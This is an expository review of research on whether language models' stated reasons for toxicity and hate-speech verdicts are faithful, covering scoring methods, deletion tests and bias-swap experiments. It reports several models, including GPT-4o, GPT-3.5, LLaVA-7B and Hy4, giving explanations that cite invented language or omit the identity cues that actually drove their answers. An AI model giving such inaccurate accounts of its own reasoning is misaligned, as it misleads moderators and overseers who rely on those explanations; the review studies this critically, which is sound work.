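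A survey gives some independent support for the complaint about vagueness. In *Is Explanation All You Need?*, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) showed 15 AI researchers explanations that four older open models had generated for abusive-language labels. Three of the 15 named vagueness as the most common fault, and four named logical errors. After seeing these examples, the researchers rated such explanations on average 48% lower for usefulness and 64% lower for trustworthiness than they had before. When asked what makes an explanation good, 11 wanted it to fit human reasoning and only three wanted it to fit the model's. Most were therefore asking for plausibility, so their low ratings are weak evidence about faithfulness.

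Newer models can generate reasoning before they answer, but a separate request for reasons may still be needed. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a reasoning mode, whether "Stop confusing liberals with facts" was toxic. They set the reasoning effort to medium and requested a detailed summary of the reasoning, but the response contained no reasoning text. They conclude that models do not always generate reasoning even when the mode is on.

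One query isn't enough to establish how often this happens, and the instruction to answer simply "Yes" or "No" may have made lengthy reasoning less likely. The request was also for a summary of the reasoning, so GPT-5 could have reasoned without the service returning any of it. Either way, a developer who wants to audit a flag may find the reasoning missing.

### A harmless meme

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined how four models that can process both images and text justified their verdicts on 500 memes, half of them hateful. The prompt required a classification followed by a brief justification. LLaVA-7B, a small open model, flagged about a third of the harmless memes when the prompt contained no sample memes.

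LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku both classified a harmless meme containing the word "Jewish" as hateful. LLaVA-7B justified the flag by describing the text as a derogatory statement about a person's religion. Claude 3 Haiku cited stereotypical and offensive language targeting a religious or ethnic group. Chowdhury and colleagues found no such language in the meme and concluded that the word "Jewish" had triggered both flags almost by itself.

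The researchers inferred from the justifications that the word "Jewish" caused the flags, which would match the behaviour of Jigsaw's early classifier, which reacted to identity words. Neither justification gives the word as the reason. Both cite derogatory language that isn't there, so they are unfaithful if the word did cause the flags. Replacing "Jewish" with "Danish" and rerunning the models would have been a more direct test.

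Models also gave invented reasons for some correct flags. GPT-4o mini correctly flagged a racist meme about Black children, but in its justification it criticised a harmless stock phrase and ignored the racist one. LLaVA-7B correctly flagged a misogynistic meme but quoted a phrase that did not appear in it. If LLaVA-7B misread the image and based its verdict on the misreading, its justification is false about the meme but may be faithful to how the model reached that verdict.

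### Scoring the quality of an explanation

Reading justifications one by one is slow, so Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, propose an automatic score. Their prompt asks for the explanation first and the conclusion afterwards. When a model flags a text as hateful, the explanation gets a score from 0 to 1 on each of four components:

- Conclusion: 1 if the explanation states whether the text is hateful.
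- Quotation: the change in the model's probability of "hateful" when a mask replaces the words that the explanation quotes. Quoting nothing, or the entire text, scores 0.
- Group: 1 if the explanation connects a protected group, taken from a fixed list, with the hateful content.
- Consistency: 1 if the quotation score is at least 0.3 and the group score is 1.

HateXScore = (conclusion + quotation + group + consistency) ÷ 4

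The quotation component is a causal test, but it is only part of the total score. Suppose a model gives a comment a 95% probability of being hateful, and masking the quoted words lowers this to 65%. The quotation score is 0.3. If the explanation also states a conclusion and names a group, the total is (1 + 0.3 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4, or about 0.83. The explanation scores high even though the model would still classify the comment as hateful without the quoted words.

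Even a perfect score leaves the stated reason largely untested. One post reads "Calling white trash is an insult to styrofoam! The Klan is despicable." Annotators had labelled it non-hateful, but a model flagged it and explained that "white trash" is a slur that demeans White people. This explanation scored 1.0, which shows that "white trash" strongly affected the verdict but not that the model recognised an attack on White people. A model that reacted to the phrase wherever it appeared could get the same score with the same explanation.

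For non-hateful verdicts, the published formulas reward a quotation for having little effect on the probability, but the consistency component requires a large effect. An explanation for such a verdict could therefore never score above 0.75, while one for a hateful verdict could reach 1. The published averages are higher than these formulas allow, so the software presumably calculates consistency differently.

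A high score also doesn't mean the verdict is correct. On HASOC, one of the six datasets that Hu and Lee used, GPT-4o had the highest average score of the seven models (0.83) and the lowest accuracy (56%).

Hu and Lee checked the automatic scores against three expert annotators, who read 600 of GPT-4o's explanations and judged whether each one quoted words that influenced the verdict and named the right group. The scores agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. But the annotators could not observe what had influenced GPT-4o, so they could judge only whether the quoted words looked like a sufficient reason, which is a judgement of plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

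The annotators also gave their own verdict on each text. Where the model disagreed with the dataset's label, they sided with the model in 74.8% of cases if its explanation had scored above 0.5, and in only 22.7% otherwise. Hu and Lee conclude that a high score can help to find doubtful labels, and it clearly does in some cases, such as "hate white people.", which one dataset had labelled non-hateful. But the annotators could see the model's verdict and explanation when they decided. GPT-3's explanations shifted people's ratings towards whichever verdict the prompt had specified, so a good argument may have persuaded some of these annotators to accept a false alarm.

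## Does changing what a rationale cites change the verdict?

Because people's ratings of a rationale measure only its plausibility, researchers test faithfulness by editing the comment and running the detector again. If a rationale cites a word as the reason for a flag, deleting that word should make the flag less likely. Researchers also change details that a rationale leaves out and add information that it describes as missing. They have tried deletion on hate speech, but the main experiments with the other two edits come from question answering.

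### Deleting the cited words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave the standard definitions of two measures. In their work, a rationale is a set of words from the text, not an explanation in prose. If x is the text, y the model's original verdict and r the rationale, then

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r)

Here p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the verdict y for the text x. Comprehensiveness is how far that probability falls when researchers delete the rationale, so a high score suggests those words mattered. Sufficiency is how far it falls when they keep the rationale and delete everything else. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is better, because it means the rationale alone supports the verdict almost as well as the full text.

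Suppose a detector wrongly flags "The fucking train is late again", giving it a 0.90 probability of being toxic. One explanation points to "fucking". Another, which claims that the comment attacks the railway for its delays, points to "train" and "late". (All the scores in this example are invented.)

| Rationale | Text without it | p(toxic) without it | Comprehensiveness | p(toxic) for the rationale alone | Sufficiency |
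|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fucking" | "The train is late again" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| "train", "late" | "The fucking is again" | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.86 |

The word "fucking" accounts for nearly all of the flag, and the complaint about the railway for almost none of it.

These scores, like the quotation component of HateXScore, test only the words a rationale quotes, not its claims about them, and many rationales quote nothing. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes such measures as unsuitable for natural-language explanations.

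Deleting any words can also lower the probability, so DeYoung and colleagues compared each method with random choices. One method, LIME, repeatedly deletes different words from a text, records the model's outputs and fits a simple formula that gives each word a weight. For a classifier of film reviews, comprehensiveness averaged 0.187 with the words that LIME ranked highest and 0.058 with random ones. Attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that control how much it draws on each word, agreed best with the words that people had marked, but they were less faithful than LIME, with a comprehensiveness of only 0.129. None of ERASER's seven datasets is about toxicity.

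The model's verdict on an empty text matters too. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested classifiers on several datasets, including Wikipedia comments that people had labelled for personal attacks. One harmless comment read "makes sense . have a good one ." The annotators' task was to highlight attacks, so they highlighted nothing. This empty rationale scored as almost perfectly sufficient, because the classifier's verdict on an empty text was also "no attack". Carton and colleagues correct for this by dividing comprehensiveness by the drop that deleting the whole text would cause:

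normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness ÷ (p(y | x) − p(y | empty text))

If the detector in the train example gives an empty comment a toxicity probability of 0.05, "fucking" scores 0.80 ÷ 0.85, or 0.94. If an over-sensitive detector gave an empty comment 0.60, deleting the whole text would lower the probability by only 0.30, so even a faithful rationale would look weak without the correction. Carton and colleagues also warn against careless comparisons between models. On five of the six datasets, the words people highlighted were less sufficient for RoBERTa, their most accurate classifier, than for simpler ones.

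### Can language models pick out the words that matter?

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Explanations for Hate Speech Classification in Portuguese* (Carvalho, Gonçalo Oliveira and Silva, 2026) used deletion to compare language models' own explanations with those from LIME and a similar method, SHAP. SHAP estimates a word's contribution by averaging its effect over many combinations of the other words. The data were 7,000 Instagram comments, half of them offensive.

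SHAP and LIME picked influential words for two trained classifiers, a random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees. Two language models, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, classified the comments themselves and then listed the words that justified their verdicts. The researchers deleted the chosen words, ran the same classifier again and measured how many points its F1 lost:

| Source of the deleted words | Random forest | XGBoost | Llama 3 | Gemma 3 |
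|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 39 | 37 | – | – |
| LIME | 28 | 28 | – | – |
| Human annotators | 25 | 27 | – | – |
| Random choice | 19 | 18 | – | – |
| The model's own list | – | – | 21 | 22 |

Carvalho and colleagues conclude that SHAP and LIME gave more faithful explanations than the language models did. They have good evidence that these word-scoring methods find words that matter to the classifier. Deleting up to seven words chosen by LIME lowered the random forest's score by 28 points, compared with 19 points for up to seven words chosen at random.

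The comparison with the language models is much weaker. SHAP and LIME explained the tree-based classifiers, while the language models explained themselves, so the difference may lie in how easily each classifier changes its verdict. The number of deleted words also differed. For the random forest, SHAP selected about 12 words per comment from comments that average 12 to 15 words, whereas Llama 3 listed about 2.5. If a deletion left a comment empty, the researchers counted it as not offensive without running the classifier. They also never deleted random words for the language models, so it is unclear how much the models' choice of words contributed to the losses of 21 and 22 points.

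The design also penalizes methods that faithfully explain false alarms, because F1 compares verdicts with the human labels rather than with the model's earlier verdicts. If a word causes a false alarm, deleting it corrects the verdict and raises F1, which counts against the method that identified the word. Comprehensiveness avoids this problem because it uses the model's original verdict as its reference, whether that verdict was right or wrong.

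The study includes a clear case of an explanation that was faithful but not plausible. The words SHAP identified as important to XGBoost overlapped with the annotators' words less than random words did (0.12 compared with 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 1), but deleting them lowered XGBoost's score by 37 points.

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) provides a fairer comparison, because all the explanations are for hate-speech verdicts by the same language model, Qwen3-4B. The researchers swapped the racial group mentioned in each comment to measure how much the verdict depended on it, then tested which explanations revealed that dependence. When Qwen3-4B picked five words to justify each verdict, whether they included an identity word correlated with the dependence at only 0.104. The correlation was 0.194 for a gradient method, which calculates how a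 small change to the model's internal representation of each word would affect the verdict. Both correlations are weak, but the model's own choice of words was the poorer guide. This does not show which method is more faithful in general, since the researchers found that faithfulness did not determine how well a method revealed bias.

### When word-scoring methods disagree

SHAP and LIME would be a better standard for judging models' own explanations if word-scoring methods agreed. *Beyond Accuracy: An Explainability-Driven Analysis of Harmful Content Detection* (Dhara and Sheth) compares SHAP with Integrated Gradients on a RoBERTa classifier trained on Civil Comments. Integrated Gradients scores each word by adding up the model's sensitivity to it as the input changes gradually from a neutral baseline to the actual text. The classifier was right on 94% of 4,000 test comments and raised 118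 false alarms.

SHAP tended to give most of the weight to a few explicit words, while Integrated Gradients spread it across the sentence. One false alarm was a sarcastic comment about a politician looking down on the "poor, deplorable masses". A heat map that highlights a single word in such a comment suggests that the classifier reacts to that word, while one that spreads the weight suggests that it reacts to the tone, and an engineer would try to fix these faults differently. Dhara and Sheth examined selected examples without running deletion tests, so their comparison cannot establish which method was more faithful.

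Deletion tests might not have settled the matter either, because different measures can give conflicting results. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored hate-speech classifiers with the standard measures, which delete some words and leave the rest intact, and with "soft" versions, which disturb every word to a degree that depends on its importance score. They used the same Portuguese comments as Carvalho and colleagues, with attention weights as the explanations. One classifier scored higher than another on standard comprehensiveness (0.454 against 0.218) but lower on the soft version (0.430 against 0.606). *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes a similar conflict, in which the explanations that needed the fewest deletions to flip a verdict could have the worst sufficiency.

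### Influences that explanations leave out

Deleting the cited words cannot reveal an influence that the explanation never mentions. Turpin, Michael and colleagues demonstrated such influences in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), when they added text suggesting a particular answer to the prompts, the models' answers shifted considerably, but their reasoning did not mention the added text. The researchers also wrote ambiguous questions about two people from different social groups, with weak evidence that could favour either person. Models could cite this evidence to justify a choice that social bias had influenced.

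In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. In 100 answers, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it chose the younger candidate, now a man, only 30% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, personality and age, but never gender.

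Their method extends this comparison to every relevant detail of a question. GPT-4o, acting as an assistant, lists the concepts in the question, such as the candidates' ages or genders. It then rewrites the question to remove one concept or change its value while keeping the rest. The researchers collect 50 answers to each version from the model under test and calculate

causal effect = average over the edits of D(answers after the edit ‖ answers before it)

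D(P ‖ Q) = sum over answers a of P(a) × ln(P(a) ÷ Q(a))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the edit changes nothing and has no upper limit. Suppose a model declines to answer 90% of the time and names one person 10% of the time, and an edit changes both to 50%. The effect is 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.51.

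Fifty answers give only a rough estimate, so a statistical model pools information across questions. It assumes that concepts of the same kind, such as identities, have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction.

GPT-4o also reads the explanations for the original question and judges which concepts each one presents as an influence. A concept's implied effect is the share of explanations that present it as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between the causal and implied effects across the concepts in a question. A score near 1 means the explanations mostly cite the concepts that matter, and a negative score means they tend to cite the concepts that matter less.

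In one question, a Black man fidgets with his pockets and a White woman asks about prices. The model must decide who was trying to buy drugs, or answer that it can't tell. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Concept | Causal effect | Implied effect |
|---|---|---|
| What the two people were doing | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Where it happened | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| The order of events | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Their genders | 0.51 | 0.00 |
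| Their races and genders together | 1.24 | 0.00 |

The people's identities had by far the largest effects, but none of the explanations cited them. Every explanation cited what the people were doing, which had little effect. The faithfulness score was −0.24, but its 90% credible interval ran from −0.74 to 0.30. The last row combines race and gender because GPT-4o changed both instead of only race, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of race.

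GPT-4o originally declined to choose about 90% of the time and named the person asking about prices 8% of the time. Removing the identities raised the second figure to 95%, so mentioning race and gender had made GPT-4o cautious. When the identities were swapped so that the Black man was asking about prices, GPT-4o named him at least twice as often as it had named the White woman. Its explanations mentioned neither the caution nor the bias.

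Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the opposite mismatch on this question. About half of its explanations cited the people's identities, often as a reason not to speculate, but it declined to choose just as often when the identities were missing.

Across 30 questions of this kind, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. On five questions where the text settled the answer, all three models scored 0.95. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored only 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively, so explanations can be misleading even where social bias is not the issue. In a case that suggested an eating disorder, Claude's explanations always cited the patient's vital signs, which had a causal effect of 0.07, but never her mental state on arrival, which had an effect of 0.32.

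A high score does not rule out a problem, because a correlation ignores the absolute size of the effects. On a question about whether a wheelchair user or a jogger was productive, GPT-4o scored 0.80 even though no concept had an effect above 0.03. GPT-3.5 scored 0.84, but its explanations never cited the people's physical abilities, which had an effect of 0.13.

None of these questions involves a toxicity verdict, but the method could be applied to one, for example to test whether a model's reasons for flagging "Yes you are." leave out the effect of the word "you".

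### Supplying what the model said was missing

Some explanations cite something missing from the text. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested such explanations by adding the missing information. The models answered factual questions by choosing among several people or films, each with a short profile, and then said which option they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the fact that the model said was missing.

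Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, ruled out the film *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence mentioning the death, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence about Chilean football did not change its choice. Rastogi also added each sentence to an option that the model had not mentioned, to separate the effect of the content from that of its location. The added facts did not have to be true, since the model's stated reason was only that the profile omitted them.

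The main results come from two runs with the same three open models, one with four options per question and one with six. Each cell gives an odds ratio, with a p-value corrected for twelve comparisons:

| Comparison | Four options | Six options |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, at the option the model had ruled out | 3.57 (p = 0.02) | 2.13 (p = 0.15) |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, at an unmentioned option | 2.83 (p = 0.24) | 4.40 (p = 0.02) |
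| Irrelevant sentence at the ruled-out option or at an unmentioned one | 2.11 (p = 0.35) | 4.00 (p = 0.0008) |

The odds ratio of 3.57 comes from the 32 questions on which only one of the two sentences made the model choose the edited option. The missing fact did so on 25 and the irrelevant sentence on 7 (25 ÷ 7 = 3.57). That is a difference of only 18 questions, or about 5% of the roughly 380 usable questions in the run.

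Rastogi designed the study mainly to detect an effect at the unmentioned option. If a fact really influences a model's choice, supplying it should help any option that lacks it. This effect was statistically significant with six options but not with four, and only because of one model, Mistral-7B. No run showed a significant effect of content at both locations, and a run with three other models showed none at either.

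The strongest result doesn't depend on the stated reason. With six options, the same irrelevant sentence was more likely to move the model to the option it had ruled out than to one it had not mentioned. A likely explanation is that the ruled-out option was the model's second choice, so a smaller disturbance was enough to make the model pick it. Rastogi's data neither confirm nor exclude this.

The missing facts and the irrelevant sentences also differed in how naturally they read. Among the one-third of questions where they were most similar in naturalness, the odds ratio fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer statistically significant.

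This study is about factual questions, but its controls would also be useful for studying toxicity detection. Suppose a model flags "Yes you are." on the grounds that nothing suggests the writer is being supportive. A researcher could add an earlier comment, "I don't think I'm good enough for this job", and see whether the flag disappears. Rastogi's results show why the researcher should also try an irrelevant earlier comment, since any addition might change a borderline verdict.

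### Objections to tests that edit the input

Deletion often leaves text that no one would write, such as "The fucking is again". *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) explains that the model was never trained on such inputs and is unlikely to receive them in use. Its verdict may then change because of the broken grammar rather than the missing word. The soft measures that Muscato and colleagues used are one response, but partly masked words are not natural language either. Rewriting the text with a language model, as Matton and colleagues did, produces better sentences but can change more than the researchers intended, as when GPT-4o altered both race and gender.

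Deleting the words a rationale cites can leave the verdict almost unchanged if other words are enough to produce it. One Wikipedia comment in Carton and colleagues' data contained two personal attacks, but the annotator had highlighted only one. Deleting it lowered the probability of "personal attack" by just 0.001, because the other attack was enough for the verdict. A low comprehensiveness score therefore doesn't prove that the cited words were irrelevant. The highlighted attack was also enough by itself, which is why researchers should report sufficiency as well. Deleting both attacks would show whether they jointly explain the flag.

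The same objection applies to Claude's answers about the drug buyer. Its explanations cited the people's identities, but removing those identities did not change the answers. The explanations may have been false, or the question's ambiguity may also have been enough reason to decline by itself.

Even when an edit is natural and the text has no redundant causes, the test shows only how outputs change with inputs. Suppose one component of a model flags comments that contain "fucking", while a separate component writes the rationales and has learned from human examples to blame swear words. Deleting the word would remove the flag, as the rationale implies, but the rationale would be correct without using any information about what caused the flag. Rastogi similarly argues that a switch after an edit shows that a model's outputs are consistent, but that several mechanisms could explain this consistency,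 so it remains unknown whether the stated reason caused the original choice.

This objection weakens evidence that an explanation is faithful more than evidence that it is unfaithful. Whatever happened inside GPT-4o, its answers about the drug buyer depended heavily on identity, and its explanations omitted this. The objection matters less to an engineer who wants to reduce false alarms, because the edits show directly which words trigger them. It matters more to a moderator who wants to rely on rationales for unedited comments and needs to know whether those rationales help predict the detector's other verdicts.

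## Do models' stated reasons for toxicity verdicts hold together?

Moderators can check whether a detector's reasons agree with one another, even though they usually can't edit a comment and rerun the detector. A model might label a comment toxic because it contains swearing, then answer that swearing isn't enough to make it toxic. It might label a hateful sentence about one group non-toxic for a reason it doesn't apply when the sentence names another group. Such contradictions show that a rationale is flawed, but a rationale without them can still be unfaithful.

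### Asking a model to stand by its reasons

Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Faithfulness in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, devised a test that leaves the comment unchanged and questions the model about its reasons. In the version published in March 2026, Mothilal and colleagues renamed the measure "argument-based consistency". Its criteria come from informal logic, the study of everyday arguments, which holds that reasons should be relevant to a conclusion and together sufficient for it. The test has three stages:

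1. **Justify.** The model decides whether a text is toxic and lists its reasons. The prompt requires that the reasons don't repeat each other and are jointly sufficient.
2. **Uphold the reasons.** The model receives the text, the verdict and the full list, and decides whether the verdict needs any further reason. One prompt asks about reasons found in the text, and another about outside information.
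3. **Uphold the verdict.** If the verdict was "toxic", the model sees one reason at a time and decides whether the verdict needs more. If it was "non-toxic", the model sees the list with one reason left out and answers the same question.

Each prompt starts a new conversation, so the model has no record of having written the reasons.

The first stage has two metrics. Strength is high when the model is confident in its reasons and they are relevant to the text, and diversity is high when confident reasons differ from each other. The second stage has two metrics of unused information, one for each prompt. They rise when the model confidently adds new reasons, so lower scores are better. The third stage has one metric for whether single reasons are sufficient for a toxic verdict and one for whether every reason is necessary for a non-toxic verdict.

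Confidence comes from the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it generated. Mothilal and colleagues adopt a method by Duan and colleagues (2023), which calculates

uncertainty = sum over tokens of weight × −ln(probability)

The weights add up to 1, and a token weighs more if deleting it changes the meaning more. In the reason "a personal insult", for example, "insult" might have a weight of 0.8. If the model gave it a probability of 0.5, it adds 0.8 × 0.69, or 0.55, to the uncertainty. At a probability of 0.9 it would add only 0.08, so the model would count as more confident. The third-stage metrics combine this confidence with the informativeness of any new reasons, meaning how confident and how different from the old ones they are:

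sufficiency = confidence that the reason is enough × (1 − informativeness of new reasons)

necessity = confidence that a reason is missing × informativeness of new reasons

Mothilal and colleagues tested Ministral-8B and three Llama models (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters) on 1,024 texts from each of five toxicity datasets. The scores in the table are averages over the datasets.

| Model | Strength | Diversity | Unused information in the text | Unused outside information | Sufficiency | Necessity |
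|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Llama-8B | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Llama-70B | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Llama-70B has the worst two scores on unused information, but they cover only the few texts for which it added reasons. It judged its full list of reasons to be enough for about 90% or more of the texts, depending on the dataset and prompt. Ministral-8B judged its full list to be enough only three times in the whole experiment.

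Llama-3B and Ministral-8B had the two lowest sufficiency scores because they often failed to answer the question, which is different from being inconsistent about toxicity. When asked whether a single reason was enough, Llama-3B gave an irrelevant answer 60% to 75% of the time and Ministral-8B 51% to 61%. They typically repeated that the text was toxic and listed more reasons.

Llama-8B did answer, but its answers in one case are hard to defend. A comment from Civil Comments calls Eddie Lampert, the former head of the retailer Sears, a bastard who should be "drawn and quartered", and complains that the writer's spouse will soon lose a pension. Llama-8B called the comment toxic and gave four reasons. When shown only the first, about the profanity and the violent expression, it answered that the verdict needed more support (a sufficiency score of 0.04). When shown only the third, about the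 frustration that the lost pension could evoke, it answered that this was enough (0.80). Wishing a gruesome execution on someone is a far better reason to flag a comment than frustration over a lost pension, so a model that accepts the third reason as sufficient should also accept the first.

Some of these contradictions may be due to chance. Mothilal and colleagues generated one answer per prompt, with a setting that makes the output partly random. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different verdicts and explanations for identical input. Repeating the questions about Lampert would show whether Llama-8B's answers consistently favor the pension.

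### Must every reason be enough by itself?

The low scores at the third stage also depend on a debatable premise. Mothilal and colleagues hold that any single reason should be enough for a toxic verdict. Otherwise, they argue, a text that was undeniably harmful in one way could be judged non-toxic because it lacked another kind of harm. They hold that a non-toxic verdict needs every reason, because each one rules out a possible harm. If the absence of hate speech is removed from the list of reasons, for example, the text might contain hate speech.

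But two reasons can be parts of one argument. HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, so "the comment is abusive" and "the comment is about Muslims" might justify a flag together but not separately. A model that treated the second reason as sufficient would have to flag every comment about Muslims, much as Jigsaw's early classifier flagged harmless sentences containing "gay". An over-sensitive detector could therefore score well on sufficiency. The first prompt also calls for jointly sufficient reasons, so a model that follows it may be correct when it later answers that one of them is not enough.

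The premise about non-toxic verdicts has a similar problem. A model might judge "Thanks, that helped" non-toxic because the comment expresses gratitude and because it contains no insult. Removing the second reason from the list doesn't add an insult to the comment, which is still in the model's input.

Llama-70B's answers are more coherent than its scores suggest. For toxic verdicts, it rated a single reason as enough in 8% to 30% of cases, depending on the dataset. For non-toxic verdicts, it rated a list with one reason missing as not enough in only 1% to 9% of cases. With a list of three reasons, these answers would fit a consistent, though perhaps too crude, rule that one reason is too few and two are enough.

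The scoring also penalises models for giving more reasons than necessary. In 73% to 81% of cases, Llama-8B answered that a single reason was enough, yet its sufficiency score was only 0.36, partly because it then added informative new reasons, as the prompt had invited it to do. Mothilal and colleagues themselves explain that a sufficient reason need not cover everything wrong with a text, so adding more doesn't contradict the answer.

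Ministral-8B's necessity score of 0.30, by contrast, is misleadingly high. The model asked for more reasons whatever the verdict, which raises necessity and lowers sufficiency. Some necessity scores are also based on few texts, because necessity applies only to texts that a model called non-toxic. On HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, Ministral-8B's score comes from two texts and Llama-8B's from ten.

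All the sampled texts had toxic labels or high toxicity scores, so the experiment examined how models defend mostly correct flags and included no false alarms. Every non-toxic verdict was a miss according to the datasets. Running the same three stages on benign comments such as "Yes you are." would show whether models abandon their reasons more readily when a flag is mistaken.

### Why consistency is not faithfulness

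The measure's original name, "human-aligned faithfulness", makes it easy to confuse with faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Mothilal and colleagues explain that the measure compares a model's explanation with how an ideally rational person would argue for the verdict, not with what produced the verdict.

The imaginary detector from earlier flags every comment containing "clown" and explains that the comment belittles someone. It could answer yes every time it is asked whether belittling someone is enough to make a comment toxic, and its reasons would then be consistent but still unfaithful. If it instead gave the faithful reason, "this comment contains the word 'clown'", it would probably fail the test, because a sensible model would answer no when asked whether the word alone makes a comment toxic.

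Mothilal and colleagues regard self-consistency as necessary for a faithful explanation, though perhaps not sufficient. The clown example suggests that their form of consistency isn't necessary. They ask models what would justify a verdict, and a bad justification can still accurately describe what caused the verdict.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that every test that looks only at a model's outputs measures self-consistency. This broader claim resembles Rastogi's objection to tests that edit the input. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if changing part of the input changes the output, this shows that the model's reasoning depends on that part. This is a good defence of counterfactual edits, but it doesn't help the three-stage test, which never changes the comment.

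### The same sentence about women

Wang and Song made such a change and read the rationales before and after it. They used 325 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, each with a version for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Only the name of the group differs between versions, so a difference in verdicts must come from that name. The errors here are missed hate speech, the opposite of false alarms.

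Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash. For MiniMax M3.1 Flash it was 0.6, which is within the margin of error. All four models had looked accurate on the test suite as a whole.

For each miss, Wang and Song compared the rationale with those for the same template when the model had correctly flagged it. Hy4 passed "I really can't stand women like you." as personal dislike of a specific individual. It flagged "I really can't stand trans people like you." because the sentence showed aversion to transgender people as a group. Wang and Song searched all the rationales for two kinds of phrase, those that deny that a group is the target or treat the hostility as personal, and those that cite membership of a protected group:

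| Model | Missed templates about women | Missed: rationale denies a group target or calls it personal | Same templates, correctly flagged for other groups: rationale does so | Templates with a clear contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 30 | 73% | 4% | 22 |
| DeepSeek | 16 | 56% | 7% | 9 |
| GLM | 6 | 67% | 6% | 4 |
| MiniMax | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A template shows a clear contrast if the rationale for the miss describes the hostility as personal or denies that the text targets a group, while the rationale for at least one other group cites protected status.

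Part of this contrast follows from the verdicts, because the prompt asked for the label first and a brief reason last. Once a model has answered "non-hateful", the obvious reason to give is that no group is the target, whichever group the sentence names. Hy4's missed sentences about immigrants had the same contrast in 9 of 15 templates. The search patterns may also slightly inflate the figures for women, because they count phrases such as "toward a woman" as personal, and Wang and Song's description of them lists no equivalent for a Muslim or an immigrant.

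### A concealed cause or an intermediate judgement?

The comparison leaves two readings of Hy4's rationale. In the first, the word "women" made a flag less likely, and the talk of personal dislike conceals this. Matton and colleagues found this kind of omission when GPT-3.5 chose between candidates for a nursing job without ever mentioning gender. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also describes a model that acted against its own explanation after the genders of the pedestrians in a question were swapped.

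On the other reading, the word "women" led Hy4 to judge that the hostility was personal, and that judgement led to the verdict. The rationale would then be correct about the last step but omit its cause. This is plausible for some sentences. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, whereas a speaker who says "that trans person" has chosen to mention a detail, which suggests that it matters. A model could reasonably find "I really am just going to murder that woman" less clearly directed at a group than the version about a trans person, even though HateCheck labels both hateful.

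It explains other verdicts poorly. Hy4 also failed to flag "Women are just so sickening.", which is about women in general, not one person. Hy4's rationale for "women like you" identified the dislike as gender-based but cited the lack of dehumanisation or a call for violence as a reason not to flag the sentence. Hy4 flagged the version about trans people, which contains neither, so it can't have applied that requirement to both groups.

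An experiment could distinguish the two readings by keeping the word "women" and varying how personal the hostility is. If Hy4 flagged "I really can't stand women" but passed "I really can't stand women like you", its judgement about the target would probably be affecting the verdict. If it passed both and called both personal, the stated reason would explain little. Wang and Song don't report this comparison. They say they treat rationales as stated criteria and not as faithful accounts of a cause, but they later conclude that the gap reflects how models categorise hostility towards women, which assumes the second reading.

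A moderator who read only one of Hy4's two rationales would be misled. From the one about women, for example, they would wrongly expect the model to excuse personal dislike of trans people as well. They would notice the inconsistency only by comparing the two.

### What an explicit definition changed

To test whether the models didn't know that sex counts as a protected characteristic, Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which names sex, to the prompt. Hy4's gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, while GLM's barely changed. Wang and Song conclude that the definition left the gap intact. A gap did remain for both Hy4 and DeepSeek, but the data are too sparse to rule out a real improvement. The 95% confidence interval for the change in DeepSeek's gap runs from a reduction of 4.1 points to an increase of 0.5.

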